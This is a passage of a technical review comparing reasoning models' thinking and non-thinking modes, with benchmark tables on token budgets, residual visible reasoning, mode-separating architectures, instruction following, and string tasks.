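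Ma and colleagues focused their study on computation. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. It has no native non-thinking mode, so they created one by starting each response with a think block that already contained a sentence saying the thinking was finished. They used seven benchmarks: three sets of competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), the mathematics part of OlympiadBench, LiveCodeBench, and two sets of theorems to prove in a formal language (MiniF2F and ProofNet).

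In one study, researchers matched the modes by first running the model without thinking and recording its average token use. They then set a slightly lower limit for thinking mode. When a trace reached the limit, the software closed the think block and added the words "Final Answer:" so that the model had to give an answer. This method makes the average lengths roughly equal, but the lengths on individual problems can still differ.

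They measured success by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are right, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. With 3 right answers in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%.

Without matched token budgets, non-thinking mode used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than thinking mode. It did as well as thinking mode on both theorem-proving sets at every $k$. On the other five benchmarks, it was behind at $k = 1$ but caught up by the largest $k$. With matched budgets, non-thinking mode was usually ahead. On AMC 2023 with about 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% and thinking mode scored 28.9%. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking mode was better at $k = 1$, but non-thinking mode was ahead from $k = 2$. On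 LiveCodeBench, however, thinking mode was ahead at $k = 1$ even with small budgets.

A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. For theorem proving, a proof checker can. There, several non-thinking attempts matched a single full thinking attempt with about a quarter of the total tokens. For ordinary mathematics problems there is no such checker, and a simple alternative is to take the most common answer. This table gives both measures at the same token limits:

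| Benchmark | Token limit | Pass@k, thinking | Pass@k, non-thinking | Majority vote, thinking | Majority vote, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | 40.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 3,000 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 55.5 |

Non-thinking mode leads on pass@k in every row. When the answer is chosen by vote, non-thinking mode leads by only one problem on each AIME test, the modes tie on AMC 2023, and thinking mode leads on OlympiadBench. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence put non-thinking mode ahead on AMC 2023, 85.0 to 77.5, but thinking mode still led on OlympiadBench.

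Pass@k also favors a mode whose successes are spread evenly across problems. Suppose one mode has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. Ma and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own comparison. They found no consistent difference between the modes in the average variety of answers, but the variety was more even across problems without thinking. They say this does not fully explain their result.

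The experiment is good evidence that this model can do without a separate trace when tokens are scarce or a checker is available, but not that it can do without written reasoning. In one AIME example, the non-thinking response takes 373 tokens, compared with 6,099 for the thinking response, but it still works through the problem using logarithm rules. The matched budgets also cut off traces that the model would have continued, so the experiment compares unfinished thinking with mostly finished answers.

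### Repeating the result on newer models

In 2026, Nie and colleagues repeated the matched-budget comparison on Qwen3-8B and two Qwen3.5 models, using the native switch. They tested only part of the original result because they measured the accuracy of single answers, not pass@k. On GSM8K with 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.5% without thinking and 18.4% with it, a much wider gap than for Qwen3-8B. The larger model wrote longer traces, and fewer than 1% of them finished.

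Non-thinking mode's advantage disappears when the token limit is high enough for the thinking traces. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 68.4% without thinking and 54.8% with it at a limit of 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, the scores were 68.6% and 71.0%. The limit at which the two modes score the same depends on the model and the task. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-27B still scored 98.0% without thinking and 87.5% with it at 4,096 tokens.

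The formula for cut-off responses explains where the lines cross. If $A_{\text{non}}$ is the non-thinking accuracy, thinking draws level when the share of finished traces reaches

$$F(b) = \frac{A_{\text{non}} - \alpha_t}{\alpha_c - \alpha_t}$$

With the GSM8K figures for Qwen3-8B at 512 tokens, this is $(93.1 - 31.8)/(99.0 - 31.8)$, or about 91%. The true share will differ somewhat, because both accuracies change as a larger limit lets the model finish harder problems.

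The two modes can use very different amounts of computation under the same token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens on MATH-500, non-thinking answers averaged 684 tokens and thinking responses averaged 2,567. A vote among five non-thinking answers is a closer match to one thinking response, because it used 2,685 tokens in total. For this model and test, at that limit, the vote scored higher with a similar number of tokens, reaching 76.6% against 71.0% for one thinking response. A vote among thinking responses with a higher limit might score higher still, but it would use more tokens.

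### Native switches and forced blocks

A native switch is the better test of a model as its maker intended it to work. Kim and colleagues call the native non-thinking mode their strongest baseline without further adaptation, since the model's training covers that prompt. A low score with a forced block is hard to interpret because the unfamiliar prompt may have lowered it, but that prompt is unlikely to have raised a high score. Ma and colleagues' good results are therefore more convincing than bad results would have been, although the different instruction is still a problem.

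If a model has no built-in switch between the modes, researchers can also skip the comparison. Nie and colleagues tested a different DeepSeek-R1 distilled model only in thinking mode. They used it to check that short limits cut off its traces too, and made no claim about its performance with thinking off.

### Graded budgets and effort levels

An on/off test measures only two points on what may be a curve. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, forced small DeepSeek-R1 distilled models to keep thinking by replacing the closing think tag with the word "Wait". In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Comparing only two of these lengths could show either a gain or a loss. However, the decline occurred when the researchers forced the model to keep thinking,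 and a model that writes a long trace without being forced may do better.

*GIM* uses the effort levels that makers provide. Patel and colleagues treat each combination of model and thinking level as a separate test-taker, as if GPT 5.4 at low and high effort were two students sitting the same exam. The exam has 820 problems, and the published leaderboard ranks 48 test-takers: 46 combinations of model and thinking level, and two groups of people working with AI. Each model normally attempts every problem five times, and up to five other language models act as judges. A statistical model from educational testing then relates the scores to ability:

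$$y_{ijk} = a_j(\theta_i - b_j) + \gamma_k + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the score that judge $k$ gives test-taker $i$ on problem $j$, converted to log-odds (the logarithm of points earned divided by points lost). The problem's difficulty is $b_j$, and $a_j$ measures how sharply the problem separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The judge's leniency is $\gamma_k$, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the remaining error. The test-taker's ability, $\theta_i$, is measured in logits. Because all test-takers share one scale, the difference in ability between two thinking levels of the same model is the gain from extra thinking.

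For Claude 4.6 Opus, ability rose by 0.62 logits from low to medium effort and by another 0.31 from medium to high. The total gain is comparable to the gap between two frontier models. GPT 5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 from "high" to "extra high", well within the error. Across models, the step from low to medium helped most on spatial and intuitive problems (+0.42) and least on following constraints (+0.17). Gemma 4 31B is the only model in the published results with thinking both off and on. It scored −0.85 with thinking off and +0.17 at medium.

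The design has drawbacks. An ability score doesn't show which problems changed, so it can hide the kind of change seen in Test B. One maker's "medium" may also involve far more thinking than another's, and an effort setting can change the final answer as well as the trace. Repeated runs matter here too, because abilities from a single run typically differed from the model's average by about 0.05 logits, but the largest difference was about 0.30, enough to swap neighbours on the leaderboard.

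### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a comparison of the two modes:

- the checkpoint, its numerical precision, and the hardware and software
- the full prompt for each mode, and whether the off switch is native or forced
- the sampling settings, the number of seeds, and the reason for any difference between modes
- the token limit, and the average tokens that each mode used in traces and in answers
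- the share of responses in each mode that hit the limit, failed or gave no answer, and how the scoring treated them
- the rule for removing traces and extracting answers
- the number of problems right in both modes, in only one, and in neither, with an interval for the average difference
- the number of results that change when the same mode runs twice
- a comparison at equal token use, if the researchers claim that one mode is more efficient

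## Whether the model stops reasoning when thinking is off

The thinking effect measures the full benefit of written reasoning only if non-thinking answers contain no written reasoning, but they often contain a great deal.

### Long answers and reflective words

Wang and colleagues looked for visible reasoning in Qwen3-8B's answers by comparing them with those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured the answers' average length and counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often appear where a model rechecks its work.

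| Test | Measure | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | Qwen3-8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Tokens | 703 | 958 | 4,384 |
| | Reflective words | 0 | 646 | 83,703 |
| AIME24 | Tokens | 1,729 | 4,062 | 11,395 |
| | Reflective words | 0 | 184 | 12,184 |
| GPQA | Tokens | 775 | 1,365 | 7,451 |
| | Reflective words | 0 | 616 | 66,152 |

The word counts are totals over what appear to be ten runs of each test. On MATH500, they average roughly one reflective word for every eight answers in non-thinking mode and about 17 per answer in thinking mode, so the switch works well by this measure.

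Turning thinking off suppressed much less reasoning by a different measure. Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged whether the outputs of three Qwen3 models contained no reasoning, implicit reasoning (in the visible answer, after an empty think block) or explicit reasoning (inside the think block). It put 92 to 100% of the non-thinking outputs in the implicit category, depending on the model and test. Counting reflective words such as "wait" misses most of this reasoning. In one set of AIME24 runs, Qwen3-8B wrote only 24 reflective words in total, yet the judge found implicit reasoning in 98% of the outputs.

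The judge may also miss some reasoning. A follow-up paper, *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ran it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it returned "no reasoning" on all three tests. But a model that spends 703 tokens on a competition problem is almost certainly showing some working. The judge probably counted only text in which the model questions and corrects itself as reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for hybrid models that handle images as well as text, has a similar bias, because its rubric counts a response as leaked reasoning if it contains a phrase like "let me check".

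### Three measures of the text before the answer

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tried to separate style from inference. They split each response into a final answer and the visible text $T$ that comes before it, and measured $T$ in three ways:

- The Empty-Thinking Rate is the share of responses that contain a readable final answer and nothing else of substance.
- Question relevance is a score for how closely $T$ relates to the question $Q$. An embedding model $\phi$ turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, $\cos(\phi(Q), \phi(T))$. An empty $T$ scores zero.
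- The Explicit Inference Rate is the share of all responses in which $T$ contains at least one step of reasoning about the question, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option.

GPT-5.5 classifies whether a text contains such a step. Its input includes only the question and $T$, not the final answer or the name of the model, and it assigns one of five labels: generic or off-topic text, paraphrase, relevant text without inference, explicit reasoning, or unclear. Only texts labelled explicit reasoning count towards the rate.

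The measures can disagree. On a question about American military spending, Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote "The correct answer is:" before its choice. This response failed the answer-only test even though it contained no reasoning, and its relevance score was 0.31. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote two sentences giving the actual percentage, and its relevance score was 0.90. Relevance scores can't distinguish a recalled fact from a deduction, so the inference rate is the best of the three measures for deciding whether a model reasoned.

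Five people checked GPT-5.5's labels on a sample of 600 responses and agreed with 98.8% of them on average. This figure is slightly inflated because a third of the sample had no text before the answer and automatically counted as agreement. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a second judge on the full set, gave similar rates.

The experiment had six conditions:

| Condition | Thinking switch | Addition to the prompt |
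|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | On | None |
| Thinking off | Off | None |
| Step by step | Off | A request to think step by step |
| Soft limit | Off | Permission for a very short lead-in, but no explanation |
| Strict limit | Off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Prefilled answer | Off | The start of the model's own response, "The answer is", followed by an open answer box |

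Lei and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's lowest setting is "minimal", which they treated as nearly off. They ran the prefilled condition only on the Qwen3 models and DeepSeek, because they couldn't confirm that the GPT-5.4 and Gemini services let a user write the start of a response. The six benchmarks were BoolQ and StrategyQA (yes/no questions), MMLU and MMLU-Pro (multiple choice), and GSM8K and MATH (open-ended).

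### How much reasoning remains

With thinking off, the Explicit Inference Rate depended heavily on the kind of answer:

| Type of question | Thinking off | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

With thinking off, almost every response to the open-ended questions still contained written reasoning. Turning thinking off worked best on yes/no questions, but even there the prompt could easily undo the effect. Qwen3-235B-A22B gave only an answer to 98.4% of BoolQ questions with thinking off. With thinking still off, asking it to think step by step reduced that to 13.6%.

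The strict instruction reduced explicit inference on open-ended questions to 62.00%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points on average across the five models whose thinking can go fully off. Both figures are averages over models that obeyed the instruction and models that ignored it. Split by model, the results under the strict limit look like this:

| Model | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, change in accuracy | MATH, answer only | MATH, change in accuracy |
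|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B-A22B kept writing out their reasoning, and their scores barely fell. The models that mostly stopped doing so on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, lost between 23 and 49 points on it. The 15-point average therefore understates how much scores on these tests fall when a model stops writing out its reasoning.

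A milder instruction can also lower accuracy more than a strict one. On MATH, Qwen3-32B scored 72.3% with thinking off, 66.1% under the strict limit and 36.9% under the soft one. It still wrote out much of its working under the strict limit, which told it to give no reasoning, but wrote much less of it under the soft limit, which allowed a short lead-in.

### Forcing the answer to come first

Prefilling doesn't depend on the model following instructions, because the software writes the opening of the response and the model has to continue from inside the answer box. Average accuracy fell from 83.85% with thinking off to 74.66% with prefilling on yes/no questions, from 77.68% to 59.93% on multiple choice, and from 83.78% to 32.76% on open-ended questions.

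Some of this drop comes from the scoring and the format. Lei and colleagues graded the first boxed answer even if the model later corrected it. Qwen3-4B wrote explicit reasoning outside the box in 98.9% of its open-ended responses, so its score of 18.6% mostly reflects the accuracy of first guesses that it then checked. DeepSeek left the box empty, unclosed or unreadable in nearly a third of its responses across all the tests, and these all counted as wrong.

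Qwen3-235B-A22B provides clearer evidence. With a prefilled answer, it gave an answer with no working on 94% of open-ended questions and scored 40.7%, compared with about 86% with thinking off. On yes/no questions, where it had rarely needed written reasoning, it scored about 84% with or without the prefill. This suggests that the odd prompt didn't confuse the model, and that the lack of written working is the likelier cause of the 45-point drop. The size of the effect is uncertain because the prefilled runs used a local copy of the model while the others went through an online service, and because the model could still do arithmetic inside the box, as it did on at least one GSM8K problem.

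### The same questions in three forms

Both open-ended benchmarks consist of mathematics, so the results so far don't show whether models keep reasoning because the answer is open or because the question needs a calculation. To test this, Lei and colleagues took questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and rewrote them. One asks for the area of a rectangle whose length is twice its width and whose diagonal is $5\sqrt{5}$. In the multiple-choice form the model picks from four areas, in the yes/no form it judges whether 50 is correct, and in the open form it has to produce the number. Qwen3-32B gave these results:

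| Form | Accuracy, thinking off | Answer only, thinking off | Explicit inference, thinking off | Accuracy, strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 78.9% | 62.5% | 36.90% | 69.6% |
| Multiple choice | 77.8% | 10.5% | 86.95% | 52.9% |
| Open-ended | 52.6% | 0% | 90.14% | 40.4% |

A proposed answer makes a large difference. The model reasoned in writing about half as often when it only had to check a number. (The accuracies aren't directly comparable across forms, since a coin toss gets half of the yes/no questions right.)

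But switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions raised the rate of explicit inference by only 3 points, compared with the 54-point gap between the two types of benchmark. Much of that gap probably comes from the subject matter. Within ordinary MMLU, too, science and mathematics questions had the highest inference rate, at 60 to 86%, for each of the four models with a subject breakdown.

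The strict limit also lowered the model's score by 25 points on the multiple-choice form of these questions, although it lowered the same model's score on MMLU as a whole by only 2 points. Lei and colleagues stress the form of the answer, and their rewrites partly support this, but whether the question needs a calculation looks at least as important.

### Training the two modes apart

Developers who want short answers in non-thinking mode can try to train the reasoning out. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mixtures of traces and direct answers, and found four changes that shortened its non-thinking answers on MATH500:

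| Change in training | Amount of data | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples | 20,000 to 140,000 | 2,214 | 776 |
| Different questions for traces and direct answers | 40,000 | 1,438 | 943 |
| Two direct answers per trace instead of about one | 80,000 | 1,086 | 761 |
| Traces alone first, then the mixture | 20,000 | 2,214 | 870 |

Methods that shortened answers sometimes lowered accuracy. Training on traces first lowered non-thinking accuracy by 13 points at 20,000 examples, but by almost nothing at 140,000. Using different questions for the two modes made little difference to accuracy at 40,000 examples but lowered it by 7 points at 80,000. That change also didn't reliably shorten the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the other model trained.

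The final recipe used 140,000 examples in two phases. It used the same questions for both modes, because splitting them would have left fewer examples to train on. Compared with training on 80,000 examples in a single shuffled phase, it reduced the average non-thinking answer on MATH500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and the number of reflective words from 5,917 to 522, with almost no change in accuracy. On MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, it also halved the answer length, but accuracy fell from 81% to 61%, apparently because the visible reasoning had been helping the model answer correctly.

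Wang and colleagues suspect that the modes interfere because the same weights have to learn both, a hypothesis they didn't test directly. *Path-Lock Expert* acts on it by changing the architecture. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. Path-Lock makes two copies of every feed-forward network, one per mode. If $h$ is a token's vector after the attention step in layer $l$, and $r$ is 0 for non-thinking and 1 for thinking, the layer's output is

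$$h + \text{MLP}_r^{(l)}\big(\text{LN}(h)\big)$$

where MLP is the feed-forward network and LN is a rescaling step. The last `/think` or `/no_think` command in the prompt sets $r$ for the whole response. A training example in one mode updates that mode's networks and the shared parts, such as attention, but leaves the other mode's networks alone. The model needs about 1.67 times the original storage, but no more computation per token, since only one copy runs.

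The training data contained 27,000 traces and 27,000 direct answers. The direct answers came from Qwen3-235B in non-thinking mode, after a filter removed wrong, long or reflective ones. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a later release with a single mode, Wang and colleagues compared Path-Lock with ordinary fine-tuning on AIME24:

| Version | Tokens | Reflective words per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
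| Original model, single mode | 9,932 | 2.06 | 63.33% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, non-thinking | 8,665 | 6.01 | 35.33% |
| Path-Lock, non-thinking | 4,101 | 0.35 | 44.67% |

In thinking mode, the two fine-tuned versions scored about the same, 60.00% with ordinary fine-tuning and 61.33% with Path-Lock. Separate networks seem to give a better non-thinking mode. But a 4,101-token answer is hardly direct, and is about as long as Qwen3-8B's non-thinking answers on the same test.

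Results from the original hybrid Qwen3-4B support the same conclusion. Path-Lock cut the model's reflective words from 2.54 to 0.39 per answer and raised its non-thinking accuracy from 20.67% to 40.0%, while its answers grew from 4,636 to 5,597 tokens. The growth is uncertain, since the unmodified model averaged 12,506 tokens in another of the paper's runs. The model seems to have learned to reason in a plainer style, without words like "wait".

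In a further test, a stronger model rewrote the traces as concise answers with no working, and Wang and colleagues retrained Path-Lock on those. Non-thinking accuracy fell from 40.0% to 3.3% on AIME24 and from 80.8% to 64.3% on MATH500. They take this as evidence that Path-Lock's gains didn't come from imitating a stronger teacher, but it is at least as good evidence that the gains depended on visible working. The two versions may not be directly comparable, however. Wang and colleagues say both started from the pretrained Qwen3-4B, but the higher scores are identical to those they report elsewhere for the hybrid.

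### Which baseline to use

A plain instruct model is no longer a natural reference for "no thinking". Marie found that several recent instruct models, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write thousands of tokens of hesitation and partial attempts on AIME problems. Adding `/no_think` to Qwen3-4B-Instruct's prompt only shortened its AIME24 answers from 9,932 tokens to 7,950. An older model such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasons less, but it has different weights, so comparing against it can't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of the weights.

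That leaves two baselines within one checkpoint. The product's own off setting is the right one for someone deciding whether to pay for thinking mode, because that person will still get the visible reasoning when thinking is off. A baseline without that reasoning would measure the benefit of thinking against a condition that nobody uses.

The same baseline can badly mislead someone who wants to know what written reasoning contributes. In the data from Lei and colleagues, Qwen3-235B-A22B's combined score on GSM8K and MATH fell by more than half when it had to answer first. Yet it scored 94.2% on GSM8K with thinking on and 95.3% with it off, because it wrote enough reasoning in both modes to solve nearly every word problem. Comparing only those two scores would suggest that the model gains nothing from reasoning on word problems.

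An answer-only condition addresses this, but a prefilled answer, like a forced think block, may be unfamiliar to the model, as DeepSeek's broken answer boxes suggest. A written instruction is more familiar, and GPT-5.4's results are probably the most useful here. It followed the instruction almost every time and still lost 23 points on GSM8K and 29 on MATH. However, these losses, like the thinking effect, depend on how the model was trained.

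Some models reason even when instructed to answer directly. Averaging over all responses then mixes reasoned answers into the baseline and makes reasoning look less valuable. Dropping the reasoned responses is no better, because the questions a model answers directly may well be the easy ones. A researcher can keep every response in the average and report the Explicit Inference Rate beside the accuracy, so that readers can see how much of the baseline still contains reasoning.

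Liu and Honavar describe a token cap as an earlier remedy for reasoning in non-thinking mode. A cap is a weaker substitute for checking whether the model still reasons, because almost any cap leaves room for a short equation but may cut off a long answer that needs no inference. The check also needs repeating after any further training, since Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode can make thinking behaviour easier to express there.

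When resources allow, the best design runs all three conditions on the same questions: thinking on, the product's off setting, and answer only. The difference between the last two estimates $A(w_1, 0) - S$, the part of the benefit that the thinking effect leaves out. This design does not measure reasoning that the model doesn't write down, because a model that writes only "50" may have computed the rectangle's area in its internal activations.

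## How accuracy and instruction following change

Thinking usually raises scores on mathematics problems if the token limit is high enough to fit the reasoning trace. Its effect on other tasks is less predictable, and a small change in the average score can hide many individual gains and losses. The most detailed evidence of this comes from a test of instruction following.

### Small averages, many changed results

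The 541 prompts in Senthil Kumar's comparison come from the IFEval benchmark and cover 25 types of instruction. A prompt can include several instructions, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. Besides the five Qwen3 models, he tested four from Tencent's Hunyuan family, again with the same weights in both modes. All nine used greedy decoding.

| Model | Passed, thinking off | Passed, thinking on | Change (points) | Prompts that went from fail to pass | Prompts that went from pass to fail |
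|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48% | 58.96% | −3.52 | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01% | 70.61% | −2.40 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05% | 73.75% | −1.30 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52% | 75.97% | −0.55 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16% | 73.94% | −2.22 | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06% | 49.72% | +1.66 | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37% | 64.70% | +3.33 | 12.6% | 9.1% |
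| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40% | 63.40% | 0.00 | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98% | 72.46% | +1.48 | 10.4% | 8.5% |

Hunyuan-7B's average stayed the same even though nearly a quarter of its results changed. Among the Qwen3 models, between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail.

The average losses for Qwen3 are less certain than the number of changed results. Qwen3-1.7B had the largest drop, with 64 prompts lost and 45 gained. Even that split could be due to chance (McNemar's test, $p \approx 0.08$), and the evidence for the other four drops is weaker. All five models got worse, and did so again when Senthil Kumar reran them with two other seeds. But the models are closely related and answered the same prompts, so these are not five independent results.

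Some of the changed results may be noise too. The average difference between the modes varied by at most 0.55 points across the reruns, but a stable average doesn't show how many individual prompts changed. The changes went in different directions for different kinds of instruction, which is better evidence that thinking caused many of them.

### Planning and exact form

Senthil Kumar compared the modes on each type of instruction and sorted the 25 types into three groups:

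| Group | Examples | Change for Qwen3 (points) | Change for the four Hunyuan models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Total number of words, frequency of a letter, number of highlighted sections | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision (9 types) | No commas, all lowercase, exact closing phrase, repeating the prompt | −8.5 | −9.6 to −5.3 |
| Neutral (11 types) | Required keywords, JSON format, number of bullet points | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

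The Qwen3 figures pool all the instructions in a group, while the Hunyuan figures average over instruction types, so the changes can be compared in direction but not in size.

The split may arise because planning helps with some instructions more than others. To write 300 words, or to use a letter fewer than six times, a model has to keep track of the whole answer, and a reasoning trace gives it room to work out how. A ban on commas needs no plan, since the model only has to avoid them throughout, but a single comma breaks the instruction.

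A plan in the trace doesn't guarantee success. Asked for two poems with at least 300 words in total, Qwen3-1.7B planned 150 words for each, wrote 247 altogether, and added a note giving the count as 300. Qwen3-4B had to write a staff assessment rubric with fewer than six uses of the letter "i". In the trace, it went through its headings word by word and counted five, but its answer contained 69. Across the Qwen3 models, turning thinking on changed 73 of 773 planning instructions from fail to pass and 39 from pass to fail.

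Forgetting the instruction doesn't seem to be the main problem. Senthil Kumar scored how closely each trace engaged with its instruction, using a model trained to match search queries with passages. For planning instructions, the score was almost unrelated to success ($r \approx 0.02$), and its average was highest for the 39 that went from pass to fail.

### How much of the loss comes from longer answers

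Thinking also made final answers longer on average, by 11 to 67 words depending on the Qwen3 model. The median rose only for the smallest model, so for the others the increase came from a minority of answers that grew a lot. A longer answer has more places for an error such as a stray comma. If each word had a 0.1% chance of an error, a 170-word answer would be error-free 84% of the time and a 240-word answer 79% of the time.

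To see how much length mattered, Senthil Kumar kept only the cases in which the two modes' final answers had similar word counts:

| Largest difference in length allowed | Share of cases kept | Planning | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 |
| 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 |
| 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 |
| 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 |

Matching answers by length reduces the loss on precision instructions from 8.5 points to about 2, while most of the gain on planning remains. But thinking itself changes the length, so matching excludes the answers that thinking changed most. The comparison therefore can't establish that length causes about three quarters of the loss.

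Some failures also change the answer's length directly. One precision instruction asks for two separate responses, and another asks the model to repeat the prompt before answering. A model that ignores either instruction will probably write a shorter answer, and matching will then discard the failure even though length didn't cause it. Senthil Kumar therefore presents the matched figures as a robustness check, not a causal estimate.

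He also grouped the cases by the length of the non-thinking answer, which thinking cannot affect. At every length, thinking mostly improved compliance with planning instructions and mostly reduced compliance with precision instructions.

### A grouping chosen after the results

The three groups are based on the same Qwen3 results that they summarise. Senthil Kumar classed a type of instruction as Precision if thinking consistently lowered its pass rate, then looked for what those types had in common. Qwen3's worse performance on Precision instructions with thinking on therefore follows from how the group was defined.

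The group names also fit imperfectly. Writing a set number of paragraphs, sentences or bullet points requires counting across the whole answer, and JSON output requires exact form, but these instruction types are all in the Neutral group because thinking had no consistent effect on them. The Qwen3 results show only that thinking helped with some instructions that involve planning, not that it helps with planning in general.

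Senthil Kumar fixed the groups before applying them to the Hunyuan models, so these models provide a real test. All four Hunyuan models gained on Planning and lost on Precision, even though three of them improved overall and every Qwen3 model got worse overall. This is good evidence that the two lists of instructions differ systematically, but weaker evidence for his explanation of the difference, since another description of the lists might fit equally well. (His activation patching experiment, covered later, relies on the same groups.) A stronger test would use new instructions that someone had sorted into groups before running any model.

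### Counting letters and checking palindromes

Language models read tokens and not letters, so they find simple questions about spelling surprisingly hard. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, gave open-weight models six tasks of this kind, using English text for half the questions and random strings for the other half. They measured the share of answers that were exactly right. Only Qwen3.6-27B gives a clear comparison of the two modes with the same weights. These are its scores when the prompt included four sample questions with answers:

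| Task | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the characters in a string | 98.0% | 100.0% | +2.0 |
| Say whether a string contains a letter | 98.1% | 99.0% | +0.9 |
| Say whether a string is a palindrome | 95.2% | 88.6% | −6.6 |
| Count the edits that turn one string into another | 32.8% | 29.8% | −3.0 |
| Find the longest string in a list | 97.5% | 96.5% | −1.0 |
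| Extract text between two character positions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

With thinking, the average over the six tasks falls only from 70.3% to 69.0%, but accuracy on palindromes falls much more. The published figures imply that, of the 800 palindrome questions, the model got 55 right only without thinking and 2 right only with it. Almost all of those 55 were real palindromes that it rejected when thinking. It recognised 90.75% of real palindromes without thinking and 77.25% with it, and it was close to perfect on the other strings in both modes.

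The effect of thinking depended on whether the prompt included a sample question. Thinking raised palindrome accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% without a sample, but lowered it from 89.9% to 81.9% with one. Larni and colleagues suggest that reasoning traces introduce variations in format that interfere with easy decisions, but this doesn't explain why thinking helped when there was no sample. The sample may instead have led the model to cut its reasoning short, because it showed only an answer after the question, without reasoning.

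The paper's other two examples are weaker evidence than they appear. Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same in both modes on the four easiest tasks, and Larni and colleagues conclude that thinking made no difference. But their table lists zero thinking tokens for this model on every task, so it may not have been thinking at all. Alternatively, the token counts may be wrong, since they are also zero on several tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, which ran only in thinking mode. DeepSeek-R1-32B is the paper's example of a model that thinking helps, but the model still reasoned in its "non-thinking" setting, which only stopped the software from recording the trace separately.

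### Accuracy and strict limits on false alarms

With thinking on, Qwen3.6-27B answered "yes" less readily to palindromes. Whether such a shift helps depends on which errors matter. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), thinking raised precision, the share of "yes" answers that were right, on a yes/no task about symmetrical silhouettes. It also lowered accuracy, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance.

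Few people will put up with a safety filter that blocks 10% of harmless messages, however many harmful ones it catches. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested models on detecting unsafe text and on detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. They mainly measured recall, the share of bad texts caught, with the threshold set so that no more than 1% of acceptable texts caused a false alarm. They scored each text by supplying the beginning of the model's answer and measuring the probability of the label "Unsafe" relative to "Safe". In non-thinking mode, the model gave the label immediately, without visible reasoning.

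QwQ-32B used the same weights in both modes, and an empty think block turned thinking off. Its average recall over nine safety tests was 30.6% without thinking and 16.8% with it. QwQ has no built-in setting to turn thinking off, but forcing an empty block is unlikely to explain the higher recall without thinking.

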